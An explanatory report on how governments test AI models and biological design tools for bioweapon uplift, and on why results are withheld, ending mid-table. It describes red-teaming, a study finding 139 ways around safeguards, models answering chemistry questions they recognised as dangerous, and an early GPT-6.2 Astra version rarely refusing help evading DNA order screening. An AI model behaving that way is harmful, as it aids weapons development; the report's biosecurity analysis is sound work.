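# Secret government tests of biological AI models and the demand for public evidence

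## How biological AI models are tested for misuse, and why results are kept private

Governments test AI models to find out whether they would help someone make a biological weapon. The testing took shape in late 2023, when Britain founded an institute for it and the United States ordered work on similar tests. It covers both the chatbots and agents that the public uses and the specialist programs biologists use to predict or design proteins and genomes. Agencies publish some of the results. They keep others private, sometimes because a report on how a model helped would also help an attacker, sometimes because the company that supplied the model wants confidentiality, and sometimes for reasons they do not give. Scientists who build and use the specialist programs have a stake in this because a government would probably base any decision to restrict those programs on these tests.

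### Design tools and general-purpose models

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as sequences or structures, that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological parts. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shape a protein folds into from its sequence, a string of letters that stand for the links in the protein's chain. RFdiffusion works in the other direction, producing proteins that do not exist in nature.

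*Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) lists antivenom, a harmless example, among the research that such tools have already sped up. The researcher supplies the structure of a snake venom toxin and marks the patch to block. The tool returns a computer file of candidate proteins shaped to bind to that patch. Somebody still has to order the DNA, produce the protein and test whether it binds, usually for many candidates before one works.

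General-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, are large language models, or agents built on them, that were not made only for biology. A user types a question and gets text back. An agent also runs other software, reads the output and picks the next step. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra, a biologist who built up the US government's capacity to test AI models for national security weaknesses, distinguished biological tools by their output, which is DNA and RNA sequences (or, in AlphaFold's case, structures) instead of text.

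Biological design tools have mostly served people who already had considerable expertise. According to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, users often have to choose the right tool, work from a command line, prepare inputs, write scripts and interpret technical output. An AI agent can do part of this work. The Forum cites early tests in which agents could already choose and operate biological tools, and it wants testers to examine agents and tools together because the combination may do things that neither does alone. The Forum represents the companies that make the agents, but this advice is inconvenient for them because they would have more to test.

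### Uplift, and how testers measure it

Testers try to measure uplift, which is how much better someone does at a harmful task with the AI than with the other means available to them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes uplift as help beyond what the person already knows. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, instead consider what a model adds to earlier technology such as search engines. The same experiment can show a large uplift or almost none depending on the comparison, because a beginner may do far better with a chatbot than with nothing but hardly better than with a search engine.

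Pannu and colleagues describe several testing methods. The cheapest is an automated test in which a computer asks a model a fixed set of questions and marks the answers. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model do what a hostile user would want. Human uplift studies are randomised trials in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it.

The FedScoop article is about a set of chemistry questions, not biology questions. Scale AI, a company that builds tests, made the set with the US government's testing centre and named it DualChem. It has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally got half the answers right; the best got about two-thirds. Models often recognised that a question had a dangerous side and answered it anyway. The scores do not yet measure uplift, because there was no comparison group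 of people working unaided.

### An evaluation from start to finish

Take an invented case. An agency wants to know whether a new general-purpose model would let untrained people operate a protein design tool.

The agency first chooses a threat to test for, specifying who might do harm, by what route, and which part of that route the AI could make easier. Pannu and colleagues advise testers to focus on capabilities rather than lists of pathogens, and to prioritize those that could contribute to a pandemic, because a transmissible agent spreads beyond the place where someone releases it. Few threats have been clearly defined, and Rivera complains that without clear definitions nobody can say which design tools would merit controls or who should have access. Even this first step involves sensitive material. The choice may draw on intelligence about what hostile groups have tried, and a ranking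 of the routes that officials fear most would show attackers which ones to consider.

The next part of the test is the task, which in the invented case requires volunteers to use the tool to design a protein that binds a harmless target. This task is harmless, but the memo explaining which dangerous task it stands in for may be sensitive. If testers ask about the dangerous task directly, the questions themselves are sensitive, and the answer key is even more so.

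To set a baseline, the agency then recruits 200 people with no training in protein design. It gives all of them the tool, its manual and internet access, and gives 100 of them the AI model as well. For a test of a design tool by itself, the baseline would be an older tool or ordinary laboratory methods. Baseline results mostly pose little security risk, but a detailed account of how far people got with public sources would show which of those sources are useful.

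Now the volunteers do the work and experts grade it. Developers often give government testers models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Such a test shows what the model can do, which may be much more than an ordinary customer could get from it.

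A laboratory can grade a model's design for a harmless protein by making the protein and checking whether it binds. Checking a dangerous function the same way would require making something dangerous, so graders may have to rely on computer predictions or expert opinion. These leave doubt about whether a design would work. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) cautions that AI-generated designs may not be viable. Rivera acknowledges that designs still need extensive physical testing but expects better tools to reduce the number of candidates to test.

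This stage also produces the most hazardous records of the evaluation: transcripts in which a model without safeguards answers freely, prompts that got past a model's safeguards and, in some tests of design tools, the designs those tools produced.

Suppose 35 of the 100 volunteers with the model succeed, and 20 of the 100 without it. The uplift is 15 percentage points, so the model exceeds the agency's threshold for concern if that was set at 10. Allowing for chance, the 95 per cent range for groups of this size is about 3 to 27 points. With 20 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would be about minus 12 to plus 42, and the test would have shown very little. An outsider told only that the model "exceeded the threshold" cannot tell which of these two studies was run.

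Thresholds did not always depend on tests of this sort. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ computing operations. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Rivera argues that computing power was a poor guide to risk anyway, because a specialised model can be very capable after little training, and that capability is a better measure if there is a sound way to test it. That seems right, but a capability threshold depends on an evaluation that may be secret, so developers may not be able to check it on their own as they could a computing threshold.

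Finally, the agency writes a report describing the route to misuse it feared, the task, the scores and examples of what the model produced. The danger in such a report is what biosecurity specialists call an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. An agency that withholds the entire report keeps back not only working prompts, which might help an attacker a lot, but also the number of volunteers, the baseline score and the margin of error, which would help him little.

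### Who does the testing

The main American testing body began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST in the Department of Commerce. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISI is still the more convenient name because most of the center's published record predates the latest change. The center cannot require companies to submit models, so it works through voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that had not yet been released.

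CAISI is small. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the center had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader.

That counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It grew out of an expert taskforce and from the start paid special attention to chemical and biological capabilities and to cyber attacks. According to NIST, the two institutes have also tested together before a model's release.

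CAISI can draw on other agencies' expertise through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. The Commerce Department set up the taskforce in November 2024 to run joint risk assessments and red-teaming. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members included the Department of Defense and its National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

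The national laboratories are large research centres that the Energy Department funds. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is one of the ten in TRAINS (PNNL, 2024). Such laboratories have secure buildings, scientists who know the technical field, and staff with clearance to see classified material, a combination that a small office in a measurement agency lacks.

### Three kinds of secrecy

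People who ask why a result is private are often told "national security", which may not mean that the result is classified, though they often assume it does. A withheld finding, meaning a test result that a government relies on but does not let outsiders inspect, can be private on any of three grounds, and a different person controls its release under each.

Classification is a legal status that an authorized official gives to information after deciding that its disclosure would damage national security. Anyone who leaks classified information risks prosecution. In the United States, the official who classified a document can declassify it, as can that official's successor or superior, and ultimately the president. In Britain, the department that produced the document decides. A scientist with a clearance may be allowed to read a classified finding but has no right to repeat it. Some biological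 testing is classified by design. In an October 2024 memorandum, the White House told the Defense Department to advance classified evaluations of what AI models could contribute to biological threats, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's job as leading "unclassified evaluations", with biosecurity among the subjects. Unclassified results are not necessarily public, but the reason for keeping them private must be something other than classification.

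One such reason is a confidentiality agreement with the developer. A company that hands over an unreleased model with its safeguards off will want the agency to promise to protect its trade secrets and launch plans. The agency cannot drop those promises on its own, but the developer can waive them or publish the protected material itself, and a legislature could change the terms for everyone. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported in May 2026 that the administration did not disclose the details of its agreements, so it is hard to say how much they cover.

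The remaining ground for secrecy is voluntary withholding, where no law or contract prevents publication but whoever holds the result chooses not to publish it. Fear of helping an attacker is a common motive and often a good one, but there are others. Scale keeps the DualChem data private because models that have seen a test in training may score well on it without having the skill it measures. This is good practice for any test, including those on harmless subjects.

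In other cases, the reason for secrecy is less clear. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 and had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared the following month. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. The Associated Press also reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report of a plan to move three senior staff to the White House. If both accounts are right, the people who ran the tests may no longer decide whether to publish the results. Critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others think the move could bring the centre more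 influence and money. Neither account shows that anyone has altered a result.

A single report can be private for all three reasons if it has a classified annex, contains a developer's trade secrets and includes questions that the testers want to reuse. If the developer waives confidentiality, only part of the report becomes available. CAISI may be unable to give scientists the evidence they ask for, even if it wants to.

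So far, work on this issue is mostly preparation, at least in the United States. The Congressional Research Service finds that the July 2026 federal policy on high-risk biology does not prohibit purely computational research, including building design software, unless it involves an entity of concern, such as certain foreign countries. The November policy on ordering synthetic DNA places duties on suppliers and customers, but not necessarily on tool developers.

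In another field, though, the government has already tied consequences to a secret test. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, does not cover biology, but it sets up a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The government then asks participating developers for access to any model that meets the benchmark's threshold, for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The director of the NSA sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch a mistake. The scheme is voluntary, so a company that disagrees can decline to take part, but a biologist could not opt out of a binding rule. This raises the question of when a finding that scientists cannot inspect may justify a rule that binds them.

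## What governments have tested and what they have published

The main American and British announcements confirm completed evaluations of general-purpose models but don't mention a completed confidential evaluation of a biological design tool such as Evo 2, which reads and generates DNA sequences, or ESM3, which works with proteins. This is only weak evidence that no such evaluation has happened, since an agency could have run one without announcing it. Still, the debate over secret findings about design tools is partly about findings that may not exist yet.

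### Why design tools are a separate case

Evo 2 is the usual example of a tool that a government might want to test. The Arc Institute, Stanford University and the chip designer Nvidia trained it on more than 128,000 genomes, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. It reportedly predicts with 90 per cent accuracy whether mutations in a gene linked to breast cancer are harmful. CSIS worries that more capable successors could help someone design a worse pathogen, though it judged that the systems of the time were far from able to design novel dangerous organisms.

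In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged agencies to evaluate models for biological risks. CSIS later recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of the most advanced design tools, including non-commercial ones, with help from the TRAINS Taskforce and sister institutes abroad. CSIS probably would not have asked for these tests if it had known they were under way, but its staff might not have heard of a classified one.

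Developers release many biological design tools openly, as UK AISI noted in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), and anyone who downloads a tool can train it further. This complicates testing in a way that rarely applies to a chatbot on a company's own servers. The developers of the first Evo model left certain viral data out of its training as a precaution, but CSIS reports that users could add such data afterwards. Testing a tool as released might therefore understate what a determined user could get from it. The testing agency would have to decide how much extra training to assume, and outsiders could not interpret the result without knowing that decision.

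Open release also removes one reason for secrecy. An agency that downloads a public tool has made no promise of confidentiality to the developer, so it could keep the result private only by classifying it or choosing not to publish. The developer could test the same version itself, but it could not tell whether it had repeated the agency's experiment unless it knew what task the agency had set.

### The orders of 2023 and 2024

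The US government first addressed biological design tools through a reporting requirement in the October 2023 executive order, which set a lower computing threshold for them than for other models. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, also asked for public comment on chemical and biological models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the reporting requirement no longer applied when the Arc Institute and its partners announced Evo 2 on 19 February.

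The tests it published in this period were of general-purpose models. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They had tested both models before release, and biology was among the subjects. The institutes' voluntary agreements with developers evidently allowed them to publish something about biology.

The fullest public plan for secret biological testing is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, usually called NSM-25, which President Biden signed in October 2024. It split the work by classification and gave the unclassified part to the AI Safety Institute. Within 180 days, if companies cooperated, the institute was to test at least two frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, before their release. The tests had to cover whether a model could speed up the development of biological or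 chemical weapons.

The White House mainly asked agencies to prepare for classified tests. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had 210 days to draw up a roadmap for future classified evaluations of chemical and biological threats, in consultation with the Defense Department. Homeland Security was to supply information about threats and help judge whether proposed tests were feasible. The Energy Department had 270 days to set up a pilot project with the staff and buildings to run the classified evaluations.

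Testing models for nuclear risks had a much shorter timetable. The White House gave the Energy Department 120 days to seek the ability to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, using classified threat information where necessary, and wanted the first evaluations soon after. The department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) describes its role as leading the nuclear tests but coordinating across government on the chemical and biological ones. One likely reason for the difference is that the department already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, while expertise on dangerous pathogens is spread across health, defence and agriculture agencies and universities.

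The White House also wanted the roadmap to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the evaluations for work on offensive weapons. An international treaty bans the development of biological weapons. To other countries, a classified government study of how an AI model could make a pathogen more dangerous might look a lot like a violation, and the more the government hides, the harder it becomes to show that it is complying. Secrecy therefore hurts the government as well as the scientists who want to see the results.

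The order for classified evaluations concerned "advanced AI models", a phrase broad enough to include design tools. But the provisions specifically about models trained on biological data dealt with guidance and publication. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists them. Agencies that released such models were to follow the AI Safety Institute's safety guidance where feasible. The National Science Foundation was to bring research institutions and publishers together to agree on voluntary standards for publishing models and data sets. The White House's science office and others had 540 days to write guidance on the benefits and risks of computational biology.

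NSM-25 also required any agency that tested a model to share the results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. The institute was to tell the developer what it had found and send the president a report at least once a year. That report had to cover the findings, any fixes the institute thought necessary, and whether the scientific methods behind the tests were adequate. The assessment of methods is close to what a sceptical biologist would ask for, but the White House did not require anyone to publish it.

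It is also unclear how much of the plan officials carried out. The roadmap was due in May 2025 and the pilot project in July, both several months after the change of president. Neither the memorandum that later replaced NSM-25 nor NIST's 2026 announcement of new testing agreements mentions the roadmap or the pilot project. NSM-25 therefore shows that the government intended to run classified biological evaluations, but it is not evidence that anyone did.

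### The replacement of NSM-25

On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance, and replaced the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence agencies faster and ensuring that no supplier can switch off a system they depend on. It does not contain the words "biological" or "chemical".

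It does deal with testing, but only of the AI systems used in national security work. Within 120 days, the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for these tests, at the appropriate level of classification. Such tests are meant to show whether a system is reliable enough for an analyst or a soldier, and a model could pass all of them and still be dangerous in the hands of a terrorist. The White House also told security agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, which might include joint red-teaming, to help protect the most advanced American AI from theft and copying. CAISI has no part in either task.

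Biological testing may not have ended in June. The president also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which may well deal with biology. Agencies do not need a memorandum to run tests that fall within their ordinary duties, and NIST still lists biosecurity among the subjects of CAISI's unclassified work. But outsiders can certainly find out less than before. Anyone could read in NSM-25 that the government planned classified biological evaluations, which departments would prepare them and what they had to consider. If such a plan is now in force, it is not in the published text.

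### More than 40 evaluations

A month before the new memorandum, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which the government had renegotiated to fit the Action Plan and the commerce secretary's directives. NIST gave its total of more than 40 completed evaluations in the same announcement. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST said only that the agreements support such testing, meaning that they permit it. This does not establish whether any of these companies' models has undergone a classified test.

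Outsiders can learn very little about biology testing from the figure of 40. NIST did not break it down by subject, by developer or by whether the work was classified, and the announcement mentions neither biology nor design tools. The 40 evaluations could cover 40 models examined once each or a handful examined many times. Google DeepMind is an ambiguous case because it makes both Gemini, a general-purpose model, and AlphaFold, the protein tool. NIST wrote of "frontier AI capabilities", which suggests Gemini but does not rule out AlphaFold.

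CAISI had published some of its work before this. Nextgov/FCW mentions an evaluation of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which CAISI concluded underperformed on accuracy, security and cost. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so CAISI could test them without an agreement and owed the company no confidentiality. That may be enough to explain why it published a report on a Chinese model while saying so little about unreleased American ones. A report on a foreign competitor's failings is also easy for an administration to like. NIST says one purpose of the agreements is to gain a clear view of "the state of international AI competition."

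### The halt to CAISI's publications

In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put Trump's June executive order on testing into effect. White House officials had also reportedly told it to take down the May announcement. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, attributes these claims to unnamed people familiar with the matter. CAISI continued to test models internally and work with other agencies.

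According to that account, the White House wanted more control as its worries about national security grew, especially after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to carry out cyberattacks. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, and some resented it because they believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. These reasons have little to do with any particular finding. OpenAI and other companies argued for preserving CAISI's power. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow the release of models. A spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and told the Journal that the whole administration was working closely together.

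CNA, relaying The Information, reported in October that about six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science office, to help manage CAISI. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run the centre when he reportedly told it to stop, which may explain how a White House official could silence a unit of the Commerce Department.

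The centre was also short of leaders who might have resisted. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The Journal identified the dismissed man as a former Anthropic researcher and reported that some officials linked his removal to the administration's feud with that company.

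The Journal reported that the halt was meant to last while officials implemented the order. They had finalised the testing framework by the beginning of August, but the centre was still not publishing its research in November. Some implementation work may still be under way. The Journal also cited analysts who doubted that the earlier openness would return if security agencies gained more control, and so far it has not returned.

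The framework sets out the procedure and standards that the government asks companies to meet. Its secrecy differs from that of a test result because a company has to know at least some of the framework to take part. According to CBS News, neither the administration nor the companies have to release results or say whether they participated. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman, the chief executive, said so and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

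A government can describe who tests a model, for how long and what happens afterwards without revealing the test questions. The questions themselves may need to stay secret, because the order relies on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and developers who knew the questions could train for them. The order does not cover biology, so the framework may not affect design tools, but biologists cannot check this while the text is unpublished.

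One of the centre's partners has published results on a dangerous subject during the halt. In late October Scale AI published the overall scores from DualChem, its chemistry test with CAISI. The test covers general-purpose models, and Scale released it under its own name. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject, and that the policy decisions were the government's to make.

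Whether the centre starts publishing again may depend on the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its remit includes biosecurity, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Trump gave it 120 days to make recommendations, which would make them due in early 2027.

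### The NIST study that never came out

An earlier case gives reason to doubt that officials hold back test results because the results are dangerous. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The targets included Llama, Meta's openly released language model, and a program that generates video avatars. None was a biological design tool, and the researchers looked for problems such as disinformation and leaks of personal data.

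Participants in an AI vulnerability study found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. They also tested NIST's framework for managing the risks of generative AI and reported that some of its categories were too vague to use. NIST never published the finished report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays an investigation by WIRED, cites several people who said officials wanted to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that hostility to work on diversity was to blame. Another theory was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

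All of this comes second-hand from anonymous sources, and no official has confirmed the motive. Publishing the full report would have carried some risk, because its 139 working methods for defeating safeguards could help attackers. But companies could have fixed the flaws first, and a summary could have left the methods out. The criticism of NIST's categories would not have helped attackers, and it would have been useful to companies trying to apply the framework. None of the people quoted cited an information hazard as the reason for withholding the report.

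A former NIST employee said that getting similar studies out had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared it to the way politics had once held back research on tobacco and climate change. The following July, the Trump administration's Action Plan called for just this kind of red-teaming. Scientists who suspect that an agency is silent about biology more because of politics than safety could cite this case. It would show that their suspicion is reasonable, but not that it is correct.

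### What UK AISI publishes

Britain's institute, UK AISI, still publishes a Frontier AI Trends Report and papers on particular tests. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which it wrote with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and released in October, concerns design tools directly. It tests whether general-purpose coding agents can rebuild biological tools from limited information.

Some developers release only part of what they know about a tool. They may want to protect its commercial value or keep a risky tool away from people who would misuse it. This works only if outsiders can't reconstruct what the developer held back. If an AI agent can reconstruct it from a published paper, restricting access to the original tool achieves much less.

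To find out, the testers gave a coding agent selected details about a tool from the scientific literature and asked it to write the code and train the model with a fixed amount of time and computing power. The agent worked in a sealed computing environment without internet access, so it couldn't download the finished tool or look up the missing details. The testers could then compare its version with the original.

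An agent may have seen a published tool's code in training, in which case it could succeed by remembering it. *ReproBAIT* found moderate evidence consistent with memorisation, which varied between agents, but could not determine how much it contributed to the results. This matters for policy because an agent can't remember a tool that its developer never published, so success on famous tools may exaggerate the threat to secret ones. Readers can raise this objection only because the testers published their method and its weaknesses.

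The test measures how easily an agent can copy a design tool. It does not assess whether any tool is dangerous, so a government could not cite it as evidence that Evo 2 or ESM3 needs restricting. It might support an argument that restrictions would not work for long. Even the British publication closest to the subject is therefore, strictly speaking, an evaluation of general-purpose agents.

UK AISI decides which of its findings to make public, and it does not publish everything. It says its chemistry and biology team shares findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments. The difference between Britain and the United States is therefore partly one of degree, but it has been large since June. The British government has recently published a paper on AI and design tools that includes its limitations, while CAISI offers the public nothing comparable.

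Britain is also setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which may give officials closer contact with design tools. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million between them, mostly in computing, credits and access to models. Basecamp Research, a British company, will provide its own biological AI models. The announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, describes work on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments, but gives the lab no role in testing models for misuse.

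### Publication by a private tester

While CAISI was silent, SecureBio published a biological assessment of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October 2026, three weeks before the public release, and included versions with some or all of the biological safeguards removed. CAISI has much the same arrangement with developers. SecureBio delivered its final report to OpenAI on 13 November, four days before the release. On 2 December it published a summary, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), and a full technical report with its methods, results and limitations.

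SecureBio's main finding was about safeguards. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate filters, called classifiers, that block them. SecureBio asked an early version of the model, received with the filters off, for help evading the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders. The model rarely refused, although earlier models had. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided a new version that refused every such request. With all the safeguards on, the model had refused throughout. On biological ability, SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no clear jump.

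This summary would be of little use to an attacker, because it describes the general kind of request and a fault that OpenAI had already corrected. It also covers what SecureBio tested, under which conditions, and how OpenAI responded. SecureBio depends on developers for early access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, and it had no power to delay the launch. Because it tested a general-purpose model, its report adds nothing to public knowledge of the dangers of design tools. Still, within three weeks of the launch, SecureBio published these details about a model it had examined without safeguards. CAISI's undisclosed agreements may prevent it from doing the same.

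## The case for withholding results

People who defend withholding need only show that some details in the test results would help an attacker a lot and that publication is permanent. An agency can release a private report later, but it cannot recall the copies once the report is published.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, add that uncertainty about how hazardous something is should usually make people more careful, because underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it. They also conclude from this that information that clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable. This is awkward for an agency that publishes nothing, because a sound test result is information of that kind.

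Better tests also produce more dangerous reports. A laboratory demonstration would remove the doubt that a computer prediction leaves, but it would also show an attacker that the route works. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders to take as few steps as possible towards an actual hazard. Anything further is probably a job for threat-assessment professionals who work under security classification. An agency may therefore have the most reason to withhold the evidence most likely to persuade a sceptical biologist.

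### How true information can do harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for this argument. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts the harms that true information can cause into types, four of which apply to a test report.

A data hazard is a risk created by the spread of specific data. Nick Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. In a test report, the data might be a harmful design or a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. Someone could use either without understanding why it works.

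An idea hazard is a risk created by sharing a general idea, even without the details. A capable reader can work out the details, and sometimes learning that something is possible is enough to make someone try it. If an agency reported that a certain kind of extra training turns a harmless design tool into a dangerous one, the report would pose an idea hazard even with every number removed.

An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. An attacker has to search through countless ways of doing harm for one that suits him, and anyone who points to the most promising ones shortens the search. Bostrom observes that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy. In one apparent case, according to Lewis and colleagues, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons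 programme.

A signalling hazard is a risk that comes from what a communication reveals about its sender. Bostrom was thinking mainly of reputations, such as those of academics who avoid a subject because it attracts cranks, but the idea also applies to testing agencies. Publishing detailed work on making pathogens more dangerous can alarm foreign governments, just as secret work can. If an agency normally publishes its results, its silence about one tool suggests that it found something.

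The best argument for keeping all results secret is probably that if an agency withholds only its alarming results, people can infer that any withheld result is alarming. The agency could also prevent this by publishing the same few facts about every test, whatever the outcome.

Bostrom catalogued these harms without trying to establish how common or serious they are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information. His paper gives an agency reasons to check a report before releasing it, but doesn't settle whether the report should be released.

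Whether to withhold results depends partly on who the likely attackers are. If they are few and highly skilled, Lewis and colleagues argue, defenders can share information that is easy to discover, because such attackers probably have it already. If they are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easy discovery can be risky, because many of them would never have made it. They also warn about information that can substitute for a resource an attacker lacks. Testers often check whether an AI model can make up for missing expertise, so a detailed account of how one did would be unusually useful to beginners.

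### What each part of a test report would give away

Suppose an agency downloads an open protein design tool, trains it further, and finds that it does a worrying task much better than older software. A report on this test would contain several kinds of information, which would differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker.

The fact that the test took place is the least revealing detail. An attacker would gain almost nothing from it, because he could guess that governments examine well-known tools. If the agency keeps the test secret, scientists who build or use the tool do not know there is a finding to ask about, and they may first learn of it from a restriction.

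An agency may also withhold its verdict, for instance that the tool exceeded the agency's threshold for concern. An attacker learns little from such a verdict if the tool is not named, and scientists cannot dispute a verdict they do not know. Once a government restricts a named tool, it has revealed the verdict, so there is no longer any protection in keeping it secret.

The overall scores would include the success rates of the tool and the older software, along with the margin of error. These might give an attacker a rough idea of his chances, but scientists need them to tell a careful study from one too small to support a conclusion. The case for withholding a breakdown of the scores by step is stronger. If the tool is useless at nine steps and excellent at the tenth, the breakdown would show an attacker where to use it.

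Whether to publish the tool's name is the hardest decision. An attacker with hundreds of tools to choose from would save time by learning which one worries the government, especially if he also knew the verdict. The name and the verdict are each fairly harmless alone, but together they show an attacker which tool to use. Without the name, though, the developer does not know that there is anything to fix, and no other laboratory can try to repeat the result. If the tool runs only on a company's servers, the agency can name it once the company has dealt with the problem, but there may never be a safe time to name a tool that thousands of people have downloaded.

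The task that testers gave the tool could show which routes to a weapon officials fear most. But withholding it prevents scientists from judging whether the task measures anything dangerous. A tool might pass the threshold on a task that has little to do with making a weapon, and nobody outside the agency would notice. A general description of the type of task would let scientists judge some of this.

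The prompting or training method is close to a recipe. It could be both an idea hazard and a data hazard, and if the tool is open, nobody can block the method once it is published. Other scientists cannot repeat the experiment without the method, but the agency could still help them judge how realistic the threat is by disclosing how much computing power and expertise the extra training took.

Finally, testers may have reason to withhold the tool's outputs, because an attacker who had these designs would not need the tool. Most scientists would lose little if the designs stayed secret, because most doubts about a study concern how the testers set it up. But no one can check whether the graders judged the designs correctly without seeing them.

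The argument for keeping the outputs, the method and most of the task set secret is strong, but the argument for withholding the test's existence, the verdict and the overall scores is weak.

### RAND's procedure for deciding what to publish

Researchers at RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, have tried to set a procedure for this kind of judgement. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) wrote *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* for the center's own research and offered it to other institutions to adapt. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, but it is unusually concrete.

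The assessment has two parts. Researchers complete the first with their project proposal, usually in under half an hour. They start by judging whether the project is likely to reveal a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known one or make an existing one worse. If not, the process ends early. Otherwise they describe the information, who could exploit it, how bad the harm might be and how they would reduce the risk. They must also describe the benefits people would lose if the information stayed private.

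The second part has 16 questions and takes about an hour. Researchers answer it within eight weeks of starting and no later than the project's midpoint, when they should have a better idea of what they are producing. Four questions require a likelihood score from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain), on a scale adapted from American intelligence agencies. Others cover the consequences, including whether anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace it, and four of these yield an impact score from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The researchers repeat both parts before publication in case the project has produced an unexpected hazard.

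The four likelihood scores are then averaged, as are the four impact scores, and a further step converts the averages into what Atanda and colleagues call anchored scores. The pair of anchored scores picks out one square in a five-by-five grid, and the square places the finding in one of four risk groups:

| Risk group | What the researchers should do |
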